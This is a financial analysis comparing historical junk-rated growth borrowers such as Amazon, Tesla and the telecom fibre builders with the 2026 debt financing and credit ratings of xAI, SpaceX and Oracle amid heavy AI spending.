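Amazon soon needed the buffer. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that the company could run out of cash within a year. At the end of March 2001 it had $643 million of cash and securities and more than $2 billion of debt. Without the roughly $680 million from the euro notes, it would have run out of money by then unless it had cut spending sooner. In 2001 it dismissed 1,300 people, about 15% of its staff, and spent $50 million on buildings and equipment, down from $287 million in 1999. Free cash flow turned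 positive in 2002, at $135 million.

Amazon became investment-grade in February 2009, almost eleven years after the first of these bonds, when S&P upgraded it (S&P Global Ratings, *Amazon.com Corporate Credit Rating Raised Two Notches To 'BBB' On Strong Performance*, 2009). The agencies still disagreed about Amazon in late 2012, when S&P rated its debt AA- and Moody's rated it Baa1, according to Fortune's *Just how risky is Amazon's debt* (2012). Fitch and Moody's were also four notches apart on WeWork's notes.

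### Netflix

Netflix was profitable throughout its years of heavy borrowing. It paid for films and series up front but spread the cost in its accounts over the years people watched them, so in 2018 it reported a profit of $1.2 billion while its free cash flow was −$3.0 billion. It covered the shortfall by selling bonds, and its debt grew from about $0.9 billion at the end of 2014 to nearly $15 billion at the end of 2019. It also had about $19 billion of commitments for programmes in 2018. Its profits help to explain why its ratings were two or three notches better than Tesla's.

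Netflix came closest to trouble before it did most of this borrowing. In 2011 a price rise drove away subscribers, and its shares lost more than two-thirds of their value in a few months. Netflix raised $400 million from two investment firms to rebuild its cash. It ended 2019, the year of its largest cash burn, with $5 billion in cash.

In 2020 the pandemic brought Netflix millions of subscribers and stopped much of its filming. Free cash flow rose to about $1.9 billion, according to BondbloX's *Netflix Upgraded by Two Notches to Ba1 Inching Closer to IG Status*. S&P raised the company from BB+ to BBB in October 2021. S&P Global Ratings' *Netflix Inc. Upgraded To 'BBB' From 'BB+' On Improving Margins* attributes the upgrade mainly to a stronger business and management's clear statement that it would hold total debt steady. Burns (2021) reports that the market had not expected the upgrade.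 Moody's still rated Netflix Ba1 in early 2022, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Netflix Is Moving Closer to Investment-Grade Status*, and only later raised it to Baa3.

### Tesla

Tesla borrowed in August 2017 to speed up production of the Model 3, its first mass-market car, as DW's *Tesla to issue new debt* (2017) reported. It had burned about $1.2 billion in the previous quarter. Investors wanted more than the $1.5 billion on offer, so Tesla sold $1.8 billion (24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s Junk Bonds as Hot as Tesla Stock* (2017)). Investors were putting so much money into junk bonds that yields had fallen close to a three-year low, according to Arab News' *Tesla raises $1.8 billion in first junk bond offering* (2017).

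The price of Tesla's notes left lenders almost no margin for defaults, and buyers of WeWork's bonds got better terms. Government bonds of the same length as Tesla's notes yielded about 2.1%. If lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar after a default, Tesla's notes would return the same as government bonds at a five-year default rate of about 23%, and 22% of B- companies default within five years.

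Tesla had planned to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017 but did not reach that rate until mid-2018. Moody's cut Tesla's notes to Caa1 in March 2018. Tesla burned another $1.8 billion in the first half of that year and had $2.2 billion in cash left. Elon Musk, its chief executive, later said the company had come within about a month of bankruptcy. Then the Model 3 began to sell in volume, and free cash flow turned positive in the third quarter, at about $0.9 billion.

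Tesla repaid a $920 million convertible bond in March 2019, raised more money that May and sold over $12 billion of shares in 2020. It repaid its 2017 notes in 2021, four years early. S&P raised its rating to investment grade in October 2022, and Moody's did the same in March 2023.

### The telecom builders

In the late 1990s dozens of American and European companies borrowed to lay fibre, expecting internet traffic to double every few months. Traffic roughly doubled each year instead, and new equipment let each strand of fibre carry many times more data. This left far more capacity than anyone needed, and prices on the busiest routes collapsed.

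XO Communications, which built networks in American cities, was rated single-B while it was borrowing. It stopped paying interest in late 2001, and Moody's counted its $4.9 billion of bonds among the year's five largest defaults, according to *Defaults hit new record levels, says Moody's*. When XO left bankruptcy, its secured lenders took nearly all of the company. Unsecured noteholders received 5% of the new shares, plus warrants and rights to buy more, a package worth very little compared with what XO owed them.

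WorldCom was much larger and had been investment-grade until May 2002, about ten weeks before it filed for bankruptcy. It had hidden billions of dollars of costs, so its accounts were badly wrong, and so were the ratings that relied on them. S&P puts the defaulted debt at $30 billion. WorldCom's own bondholders got back about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares.

Fraud does not explain the other telecom defaults. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) gives 17.67% as the highest annual default rate for telecom companies, including both investment-grade and junk-rated ones. The highest rate for all industries together since 1981 was 4.15%, in 2009. In the first half of 2002, telecom companies made up 37% of defaulting issuers and 55% of the defaulted amount, according to Moody's figures in Investment Executive.

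Lenders also recovered unusually little. American telecom bonds that defaulted in 2002 traded at about 16 cents on the dollar soon afterwards, compared with 25 cents for all junk bonds that defaulted that year. In Europe, where telecom companies accounted for most of the junk-bond defaults in 2001, bondholders had recovered an average of 6 cents by that autumn (ThinkAdvisor's *Fitch Predicts 10% Default Rate On Euro Junk Bonds* (2001)).

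### What separated the two groups

Fast revenue growth did not save XO, whose revenue rose by about 74% in 2001, to $1.26 billion, in the year it defaulted. XO failed because it could not both pay the interest on its debt and keep running its network. Having to repay its bonds was not the cause, since most were not due for years. At an average rate of 10%, interest on its $4.9 billion of debt comes to $490 million a year, or 39% of its revenue, although some of that was not yet payable in cash. By comparison, interest was about 4% of revenue at Amazon in 2000 and at Tesla in 2017, and less than 3% at Netflix in 2018.

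WeWork would look like a survivor on that measure alone, because the interest on its notes was only 6% of its 2017 revenue. But it had also promised rent equal to 80% of that revenue. The ratio separates the survivors from the failures only if it includes every payment the company is obliged to make. Netflix had large commitments too, owing more than a year's revenue for programmes, but its subscribers already paid enough to cover most of its annual spending.

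Access to new equity mattered a great deal, and the best evidence comes from inside the telecom industry. Level 3, another fibre builder, had billions of dollars of debt and suffered the same fall in prices as XO. It had about $1.5 billion of cash at the end of 2001, and in July 2002 Berkshire Hathaway and two fund managers bought $500 million of its convertible notes. It never went bankrupt. XO had also found investors willing to put in $800 million, but only if its bondholders gave up most of what it owed them, and the deal fell through. (Level 3 later became part of Lumen, whose debt exchange in October 2024 was the largest default of that year in S&P's study, at $38.7 billion.)

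Tesla could sell shares whenever it chose, even in its worst months, but Amazon could not rely on doing so. By September 2001 Amazon's shares had fallen by more than 90% from their peak, and the only sizeable equity it raised that year was $100 million from AOL. It funded itself with money it had borrowed before the market fell. The useful test for a lender is therefore how long a company could last if nobody would buy its shares.

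Being able to cut spending also helped, though it is hard to identify in advance which spending can be cut. Amazon cut its capital spending by more than 80% in two years while its revenue kept growing, which is strong evidence that its losses were partly voluntary. When the pandemic stopped filming, Netflix's cash flow improved by about $5 billion in a year, and when filming resumed in 2021 the company roughly broke even. Tesla could not have stopped work on the Model 3 in 2017 without losing the sales it needed to survive. It stayed solvent by finishing the project, so a borrower can survive without being able to cut its spending. A fibre network is harder to interrupt than a warehouse programme because a half-built line earns nothing, and stopping construction did not reduce the interest XO owed on its existing debt.

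Physical assets gave lenders less protection than they might have expected. The telecom builders owned far more physical assets than Amazon did, including cables, ducts and switching centres, yet their lenders recovered less than average. Sellers were all offering the same kind of asset at the same time, and the few buyers with cash could choose among them. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million, valuing all its shares at about $407 million. Amazon, Netflix and Tesla offer no evidence on recovery, because their lenders never had to sell any assets.

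The survivors therefore had fixed payments that were small for their size, and enough cash, or shareholders willing to put in more, to last until the business could fund itself. Timing also mattered. If Amazon had tried to sell its euro notes three months later, it might well have found no buyers.

### The borrowers that drop off the list

Defenders of lending to loss-making companies often cite Amazon and Tesla, but people remember those two because they succeeded. eToys, an online toy shop, sold $150 million of convertible notes in December 1999 and was bankrupt by March 2001. Fisker, an electric-car maker, sold $667.5 million of convertible notes in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in 2024. At the time, a lender would have seen fast growth (or the promise of it), a new market and large losses at either company, much as at Amazon and Tesla.

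When only successful companies are studied, any trait they share can look like a cause of their success. Amazon and Tesla both had very ambitious leaders who put growth before profit, but so did WeWork. Judging whether a trait helps requires knowing how common it was among companies that failed.

S&P's default study avoids this problem because it covers every company S&P rated. On average, this is where they stood five years later:

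| Grade at the start | Investment grade | Still speculative grade | Defaulted | Rating withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (B+, B and B-) | 1.3% | 38.7% | 16.4% | 43.6% |
| CCC and below | 0.6% | 16.5% | 48.2% | 34.7% |

For each B company that had become investment-grade, about twelve had defaulted. For CCC companies the ratio was about 75 to one. (The default rates differ slightly from those given earlier because this table uses only groups that S&P could follow for the full five years.) Tesla's rise from B- to BBB in just over five years was roughly a one-in-75 result for a company in the B range. Amazon's rise took too long to appear in a five-year count, but even after seven years only 1.8% of B companies were investment-grade.

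These figures somewhat understate success. S&P withdraws a rating when, for example, a company repays its rated debt or a stronger company buys it, and lenders usually do well in both cases. Lenders can also get their money back without an upgrade. Over ten years, about 78% of companies rated B and half of those rated CCC or below avoid default. Many companies rated Caa2 repay their debts, so Amazon's survival doesn't show that Moody's was wrong to give it that rating in 1998.

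The average B company may not be a fair comparison. Most B companies have positive EBITDA and grow slowly, and many belong to private equity firms that have loaded them with debt. A young company with $50 billion of cash and negative EBITDA could be safer or riskier, and S&P publishes no separate record for such companies. The telecom builders are closer in some ways, because they too spent heavily on infrastructure before there was demand for it. But choosing them because they crashed would be the same mistake as choosing other companies because they succeeded. From 1981 to 2024, an average of 2.47% of telecom companies defaulted each year, compared with 1.50% of all rated companies.

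Lenders have more reason than shareholders to care about the failures. Amazon's 1998 notes yielded about 4.3 percentage points more than government bonds when they were sold. A lender who lost 90 cents on the dollar at a company like XO would need 21 years of that extra interest on an investment of the same size to make up the loss, or five years of it on about four such investments.

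## xAI and SpaceX: an AI developer alone and inside a larger company

In June 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, borrowed for five years at 12.5%, even with assets pledged as collateral. A year later xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which borrowed for five years at 5.35% without collateral. xAI was still spending more cash than it brought in, but lenders could now be repaid from SpaceX's satellite income and the $85.7 billion SpaceX had just raised by selling shares.

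### xAI borrows alone

xAI raised $5 billion of debt in 2025. Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* gives the coupon on the notes as 12.50%, or $375 million of interest a year. The rest was a loan, which Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes as first-lien, meaning that the lenders had first claim on the collateral.

xAI had no credit rating, and orders came to only about 1.5 times the debt on offer, according to Catenaa's *Musk’s xAI Closes $5 Billion Debt Deal Despite Modest Demand* (2025). Morgan Stanley, which arranged the debt, called it oversubscribed, as Reuters' *Musk’s xAI raises $5 billion each in fresh debt and equity* (2025) reports. Both can be true, but the terms suggest that demand was weak. A Reuters story on MyJoyOnline puts the opening offer at roughly 12% on the notes and 700 basis points over a benchmark overnight rate on the floating-rate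 loan. xAI ended up paying 12.5% and 725 basis points, according to Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan*.

Five-year government bonds yielded about 4% at the time, so the spread on the notes was roughly 850 basis points. Two months later, the average spread for BB-rated companies was 181 basis points.

In January 2026 xAI turned to leasing. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a vehicle run by Valor Equity Partners, a long-time investor in Musk's companies. The vehicle was buying $5.4 billion of Nvidia chips and other equipment to lease to an xAI subsidiary. Valor's side put in the other $1.9 billion and would take the first losses.

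### SpaceX takes on the debt

SpaceX agreed to buy xAI in February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Techzine's *Apollo and xAI close in on $3.4 billion deal for Nvidia chips*. SpaceX then guaranteed the chip lease. State Street lists the debt behind that lease with a 7.375% coupon, a five-year life and a private investment-grade rating. The coupon was about five percentage points lower than the one on xAI's notes, though the chips and Valor's money explain part of the difference.

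SpaceX also had to deal with the debts of X, formerly Twitter, which xAI had bought in March 2025. X still owed about $12.5 billion from Musk's takeover in 2022. SpaceX arranged a bridge loan of up to $20 billion to repay the debts of both X and xAI. A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that a company plans to replace. Octus gives the fixed rate on X's debt as 9.5%. If all $17.5 billion of the combined debt had carried fixed rates, the interest would have been about $1.8 billion a year. At the average coupon of the bonds SpaceX sold in June, interest on the same amount is about $1.0 billion a year.

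In return, SpaceX's lenders and shareholders took on xAI's losses. The combined company lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion, after a profit of $0.8 billion the year before. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) puts the company's free cash flow at −$14.1 billion in 2025 and cites an analyst's estimate of −$28 billion for 2026.

### Why the agencies chose investment grade

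All three big agencies published their first ratings of SpaceX on 18 June 2026, less than a week after its shares began trading. Each gave a stable outlook.

| Agency | Rating | What the agency expects |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Baa1 (equal to BBB+) | Strong growth in revenue and earnings through 2028, mainly from Starlink |
| Fitch | BBB+ | Leverage within or below management's target of 2 to 3 |
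| S&P | BBB | Adjusted leverage below 2.0 through 2029 |

(GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* swaps the Fitch and S&P ratings.)

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, did the most to support the ratings. *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high* (Mealha, 2026) reports that Starlink had 12 million subscribers by early June and that Moody's called it the company's main source of cash. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, Moody's used its method for telecoms companies because Starlink brought in most of SpaceX's revenue and earnings. Bankers have since cited SpaceX as a precedent for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no telecoms business.

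The agencies also counted SpaceX's rockets in its favor. The company has carried more than 80% of the mass sent into orbit worldwide since 2023. Fitch thought rivals would struggle to enter that market during its forecast period, according to GMT8 Press' *SpaceX receives an investment-grade rating of BBB+ from Fitch Ratings* (2026).

SpaceX had more than $100 billion of cash on 19 June. It told the agencies that it would keep at least $25 billion and had no plans for dividends or share buybacks. At a cash burn of $28 billion a year, it would reach that minimum in about two years and eight months. It could also pay in shares, and that month it agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion of stock.

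The AI business counted both for and against SpaceX's credit rating. Moody's pointed to contracts worth $75 billion to supply computing to Anthropic and Google, but said the cost of building data centres, years of negative free cash flow and uncertain returns limited the rating. S&P expected free cash flow to be negative through 2029, with the cash outflow rising sharply in 2027 and again in 2028.

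Governance was another shared concern. Musk controls most of the votes, so independent directors can do little to restrain him. Fitch called SpaceX's dependence on him a "key rating constraint".

The agencies nevertheless treated the cash burn as "elective", meaning that SpaceX was choosing to spend on growth and could stop. Fitch said it expected SpaceX to put off discretionary spending if it could not easily raise money. Fitch had made a similar assumption about WeWork, which did not slow down in time. But SpaceX has a large business that can earn cash without the new spending.

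S&P left the most speculative plans out of its rating. GMT8 Press (2026) quotes S&P as excluding Moon landings, travel to Mars, data centres in space and a large chip factory in Texas, mostly because S&P could not yet quantify them. S&P added that these plans might need long-term financing if they went ahead.

The expectations in the table show which failures would undermine the ratings, though they are not formal downgrade thresholds. For S&P and Fitch, the clearest failure would be leverage above the stated range. Moody's warned that setbacks to Starship V3, SpaceX's next rocket, could hurt long-term growth.

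### The forecast behind S&P's rating

S&P expects SpaceX's debt to rise from almost nothing, net of cash, to $132 billion in 2028, according to a Bloomberg story on Advisor Perspectives (2026). Yet it expects leverage to peak at only 1.2 that year, as Eastmoney's *标普授予SpaceX“BBB”信用评级* (2026) reports. Dividing one figure by the other gives the EBITDA that S&P must have in mind:

132 / 1.2 = 110

S&P's forecast therefore implies about $110 billion of EBITDA in 2028, nearly six times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. If the $132 billion includes the $25 billion cash minimum, the implied EBITDA is still about $89 billion.

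EBITDA could come in 40% below the larger forecast figure, at $66 billion, before leverage on $132 billion of debt reached 2.0. But lower earnings would also leave SpaceX with less cash and force it to borrow more, so the real margin for error is smaller. Delays are a particular risk. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026) found that SpaceX eventually delivered 66% of 51 past commitments but only 17% on time, with an average delay of 2.2 years. If SpaceX builds its data centres on schedule but the earnings arrive two years late, its debt could peak while its EBITDA is still fairly low.

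S&P seems to have allowed for some of this. In its rating table, a company with leverage below 1.5 and a "satisfactory" business starts at "a" or "a-", two or three notches above the rating SpaceX received. S&P must therefore have scored SpaceX's business below "satisfactory" or lowered the company's rating at a later step.

### The $25 billion bond sale

SpaceX sold its first bonds, totaling $25 billion, on 23 June. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* calls this the largest first sale of investment-grade notes by any company. SpaceX (2026) said it would use the money to repay the bridge loan in full, so the bonds replaced the debts of X and xAI and added only about $5 billion of new cash.

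| Due | Amount | Coupon | Interest a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.350% | $375 million |
| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.650% | $339 million |
| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | $353 million |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.600% | $165 million |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.650% | $233 million |

SpaceX pays the same interest on its $7 billion of five-year notes as xAI was paying on $3 billion.

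Orders reached almost $90 billion but fell to $73 billion after the banks lowered the yields on offer, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Final orders were 2.9 times the amount for sale, compared with an average of about four times for investment-grade bonds that year. The ten-year notes had a spread of 140 basis points, about 40 more than the average for BBB debt. The 30-year notes had a spread of 175 basis points.

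The notes then lost value. By 26 June, one large dealer was quoting the 30-year notes at spreads up to 28 basis points wider than at the sale. Investors had lost about $305 million on paper relative to government bonds, according to another Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives (2026). The loss was only 1.2% of the $25 billion sale, but traders could not recall a recent deal whose spreads had widened so sharply. Spreads on Nvidia's long bonds had widened by about 8 basis points after a sale of the same size that month.

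A bond's spread implies a rough credit rating. BBB bonds had an average spread of about 100 basis points that June, and BB bonds had averaged 174 in April. If each of the three notches between them adds about 25 basis points, SpaceX's ten-year notes were priced between BBB- and BB+, one or two notches below S&P's rating and two or three below Moody's and Fitch's. A further 28 basis points would lower the implied rating by about one more notch.

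This method probably makes SpaceX look riskier than investors thought it was. Many bonds in the averages mature in less than ten years, and shorter bonds usually have lower spreads. Investors were also charging about 37 basis points extra for AI debt in general, close to the 40 that SpaceX paid over other BBB borrowers. After the sell-off, SpaceX's bonds traded much like those of Oracle, which has a similar rating and also spends heavily on AI.

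Demand for AI bonds was also weakening. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on the longest-dated bonds in a $25 billion sale in July. Investors' orders for bonds from the big data-centre builders fell from nearly five times the amount on sale in February to less than twice the amount by July.

### Why the October loans cost more

In October SpaceX arranged $40 billion to pay for more chips. An entity managed by Apollo will lease the chips to SpaceX under a finance lease, which accountants treat much like borrowing to buy the equipment (24/7 Wall St., *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease*, 2026). SpaceX called the deal the largest committed financing ever for AI chips (Miller, *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*, 2026). A month later, *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (Udinmwen,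 2026) put the amount at $44 billion.

The most expensive part of the $40 billion costs up to 8.75%. In *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt*, Hoffman (2026) compares this with the 6.65% that SpaceX paid on its most expensive bonds in June. It also exceeds the 8.21% average yield on high-yield bonds that month. But the 210-basis-point gap between this debt and SpaceX's June bonds has several causes besides fear of AI.

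| Borrowing | Rate | Length | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip lease debt, February 2026 | 7.375% | 5 years | Chips and a SpaceX guarantee |
| Notes, June 2026 | 5.35% | 5 years | Unsecured |
| Notes, June 2026 | 6.65% | 30 years | Unsecured |
| Chip lease, October 2026, dearest slice | up to 8.75% | Not disclosed | Chips and SpaceX's lease payments |

The rise in government bond yields accounts for roughly 60 of the 210 basis points. SpaceX's ten-year notes imply a government yield of about 4.5% in June. By 20 October the average investment-grade bond yielded 5.91%, which implies a government yield of about 5.1% after subtracting a typical spread.

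The difference in length, by contrast, probably makes the gap look too small. Chips wear out or become outdated within years, so the October lease is unlikely to last anywhere near 30 years. If it lasts five years, the 5.35% notes are the fairer comparison, and the gap grows to 340 basis points.

The February chip lease is the best comparison because it had the same kind of collateral and the same company behind it. Its rate was already about two percentage points higher than SpaceX paid on five-year notes in June, so lenders evidently charge a lot to hold private debt that depends on chips, even with a SpaceX guarantee. The rate on such debt rose by up to 138 basis points from February to October. Higher government yields account for at least 60 of those, provided yields did not fall between February and June.

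That leaves less than 80 basis points for everything else. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026) reports that Musk described the October debt as "primarily callable". SpaceX can therefore repay most of it early if it finds a lower rate, and lenders normally charge for that right. The slice with the highest interest rate may also rank behind the others. The $40 billion total is also more than ten times what Apollo's group lent in February.

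Fear of AI still made the deal more expensive, as DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* four days before the announcement. The February rate may also understate the change. Apollo's group agreed to that financing before the merger, when xAI was a much weaker borrower, so a SpaceX-backed lease could have been cheaper even then. Even so, fear of AI probably added well under 200 basis points.

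### Were the agencies too lenient?

Critics compare SpaceX, which Moody's rated Baa1, with other companies that have received that grade. Nvidia got it when Moody's first rated the company almost a decade ago, but by then Nvidia had little debt, more than $1 billion of free cash flow and 16 years as a public company. Herald Business' *Moody's assigns Baa1, S&P gives BBB* notes that Starbucks and Lowe's have the same grade. Sal Naro of Coherence Credit Strategies, an investment firm, thought the agencies were giving SpaceX "a lot of leeway" for things that had not happened yet.

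His complaint applies most strongly to the forecasts. An agency normally gives most weight to the current year and the next two, but SpaceX's rating depends on earnings in 2028 and 2029 from a business that barely existed in 2025. All three agencies' ratings were within one notch of each other, compared with a four-notch gap on WeWork's notes. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because all three probably started from the same management plans.

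Defenders can point to SpaceX's cash. GlobalCapital, which worries that rating agencies will be too soft on AI companies, counted $94 billion of cash at SpaceX against $66 billion of liabilities. SpaceX had this money before it sold any bonds, whereas WeWork's lenders relied partly on its high share price.

Burning cash on AI is also no longer unusual. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings groups SpaceX with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle and expects negative free cash flow across the six in 2026 and 2027. However, most of the other five have much longer records of profit than SpaceX.

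The sell-off is weak evidence against the ratings. Traders blamed investors who had bought the bonds to resell them quickly, and SpaceX's shares were largely stable while the bonds fell. A 140-basis-point spread also more than compensates for ordinary default risk. If lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar after a default, they would break even with government bonds at a ten-year default rate of about 21%, close to S&P's record for B companies. This does not show that investors thought SpaceX was a B credit, since the average BBB bond also pays several times its expected losses.

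Demand was strongest for the five-year notes and weakest for the 20-year and 30-year ones. Longer bonds are always riskier, but the pattern also fits a company that has enough cash to protect lenders for a few years but whose later prospects they can only forecast.

That forecast has become more important since June. SpaceX's third-quarter filing shows that a single customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue. The sales help the AI business, but they also make SpaceX's lenders depend on another AI developer's ability to pay. They also weaken Moody's reason for treating SpaceX as a telecoms company, because Starlink can have supplied at most 65.5% of revenue that quarter, and less after subtracting rocket launches, X and other customers.

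SpaceX's spending is also becoming harder to cut, because it must keep paying for the chips it has leased even if it orders no more. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reports that the leased chips will arrive in the first half of 2027, and that SpaceX may spend up to $40 billion more on capital investment in the fourth quarter of 2026. If SpaceX pays off the $40 billion lease over five years at 8%, it will owe about $10 billion a year, more than half its 2025 revenue.

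S&P's BBB therefore looks easier to justify than the higher ratings from Moody's and Fitch. SpaceX is very unlikely to miss a payment in the next two years, and investors who sold in June because of its cash burn probably overreacted. But a Baa1 rating ranks it with companies whose earnings already cover their debts, and SpaceX has until about 2028 to show that its earnings will do the same.

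## Oracle and CoreWeave: borrowers that depend on a few AI customers

Oracle, an American software company, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, depend even more than SpaceX on a few AI customers. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted revenue, and S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- in July 2026 partly because of this. CoreWeave is speculative-grade, but one of its subsidiaries has an $8.5 billion loan rated A3 because Meta had agreed to pay for the chips.

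### Why S&P cut Oracle

Oracle spent decades selling databases and business software, which customers tend to renew year after year. It now also runs data centres for AI developers. Its cloud infrastructure business brought in 27% of revenue in the fiscal year to May 2026, and S&P expects that share to reach almost 60% two years later. On 9 July, S&P described this business as "increasing its overall credit risk" (quoted in Wisconsin Watch, 2026).

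PPC Land, a trade news site, gives a fuller account of S&P's reasoning. S&P admitted that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required" and revised its forecasts for the year to May 2027:

| Fiscal 2027 | Earlier forecast | July 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $60 billion | $90–95 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$24 billion | −$42 billion |
| Adjusted leverage | 4.8 | Around 4.5 |

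Higher component prices and new contracts account for most of the extra spending. The leverage forecast improved because Oracle had issued $5 billion of convertible preferred shares and planned to raise $20 billion more in equity. But S&P's leverage limit for a BBB rating was 4. According to BondbloX, S&P expects a further deficit of about $25 billion in fiscal 2028 and positive cash flow by 2029.

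Oracle had $638 billion of revenue under contract, roughly half of it from OpenAI. S&P thinks OpenAI can pay only if investors keep funding it and its models stay among the best. S&P judges those prospects by tracking how much OpenAI has promised to pay data-centre operators and chip makers. This measure is ambiguous because larger promises may mean that OpenAI expects more customers, but they also leave it less money to pay Oracle.

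If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centres and would have little work of its own to run in them. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports that S&P considers Amazon, Google and Microsoft better protected, because they could use idle machines for their own services and have more money in reserve.

Oracle has signed about $260 billion of data-centre leases, most of which have not started. PPC Land reports that S&P added them to Oracle's debt, but S&P's leverage figures cannot include the full amount, because that would put debt at about 13 times Oracle's present earnings. Much of this debt will appear over the next three years, as the data centres open.

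### Why the outlook was stable

Oracle is rated one notch above junk and has two more years of deficits ahead. S&P still gave it a stable outlook rather than a negative one, because it expects profits to improve as the data centres open and believes Oracle will sell more shares if the rating is at risk. Oracle has also begun to ask customers for prepayments, which could cover up to $25 billion of this year's capital spending.

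S&P could still downgrade Oracle if leverage stays above 4.5, if positive cash flow by fiscal 2029 looks unlikely, or if S&P takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or the AI industry. S&P analyst Andrew Chang expects leverage to peak at 4.4, according to Ranganathan in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. If debt matched the forecast but EBITDA were 2% lower, leverage would reach about 4.5.

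In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026), an accounting professor, uses S&P's own remarks to argue against the decision. On a call about the downgrade, S&P described Oracle and SpaceX as outliers among investment-grade companies and accepted that Oracle's current ratios were not investment-grade. It said it was giving Oracle time because it expected cash to arrive in years three to five of Oracle's contracts. Koharki also points out that S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise by 412% from 2022 to 2028 but its interest costs by only 271%, which implies a much lower average interest rate for a weaker borrower. Timing could explain part of that gap, since a company that borrows late in the year pays little interest on the new debt that year. His stronger point is that S&P said it was "playing catch up" on Oracle's spending. Its stable outlook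 depends on forecasts that it had just had to raise by more than half.

Oracle's promise to sell shares is also worth less than it was, because by early August its share price had halved since June. Raising $20 billion would therefore take twice as many shares. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached 215 basis points a year, compared with about 80 for its peers. That was more than the average spread on BB bonds in April, so investors were treating Oracle roughly as a BB company.

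### Moody's and Fitch

Oracle returned to investors in November with plans to sell $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares. Moody's and Fitch kept their ratings one notch above S&P's.

| Agency | Rating | Outlook | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | Stable | 9 July 2026 |
| Moody's | Baa2 (equal to BBB) | Negative | 2 November 2026 |
| Fitch | BBB | Stable | 2 November 2026 |

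Moody's attributed its negative outlook on Oracle to the cost of the company's AI programme, doubts about funding and reliance on OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site 东方财富网 (*穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望*, 2026). Moody's thinks the whole programme, including chips and leases, could cost more than $500 billion. It put Oracle's free cash flow at −$35 billion for the year to August and its adjusted leverage above 4x.

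Fitch is more confident. 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026) reports that Fitch expects Oracle's revenue to exceed $180 billion in fiscal 2029, with capital spending falling sharply and free cash flow clearly positive. Oracle had more than $37 billion of cash and securities before the new funding, and only about $10 billion of its debt falls due in fiscal 2028. But Fitch said in February that it would act if leverage stayed above 3.5, or above 4 including rents, so it must regard the present level as temporary.

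One more cut by S&P would not remove Oracle's bonds from the main investment-grade indexes. Its ratings would then be BB+, Baa2 and BBB, so both the middle rating, which Bloomberg uses, and the average, which ICE uses, would still be investment-grade. Oracle would face other costs before its bonds left the indexes, because the interest on its $10 billion revolving credit line and the financing of a $14 billion data-centre project in Michigan are linked to its rating.

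### What losing OpenAI would do to Oracle

OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, or about $60 billion a year, according to Oninvest's *Oracle's contract with OpenAI has worried Moody's*. OpenAI could stop paying after Oracle has opened the data centres and bought the chips.

Oracle's debt in May was $129.5 billion, or about 4.3 times its EBITDA of about $30 billion. Its $260 billion of data-centre leases run for 15 to 19 years. If the payments are spread evenly over 17 years, the rent is $15.3 billion a year, which has a present value of about $149 billion at a 7% interest rate. S&P forecasts deficits totalling $67 billion over fiscal 2027 and 2028, and the planned $20 billion of equity would leave $47 billion to borrow. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted revenue, so this calculation assigns it half of the leases and half of the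 new borrowing.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Debt in May 2026 | 129.5 |
| Half of the leases, at today's value | 74.7 |
| Half of the new borrowing | 23.5 |
| **Total** | **227.7** |
| EBITDA without OpenAI's new payments | 30.1 |
| **Debt/EBITDA** | **7.6** |

Starting from S&P's own ratio for May (3.6 instead of 4.3) would give 6.9. Either result is far above 4.5. In S&P's rating table, a company with leverage over 5 starts at bb, two notches below investment grade, if its business is "strong", and at b+ if its business is "satisfactory".

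The calculation is rough. It leaves out the leases and borrowing for Oracle's other AI customers, and the earnings those customers should bring. It also assumes that Oracle keeps all its current EBITDA, although OpenAI already provides some of it.

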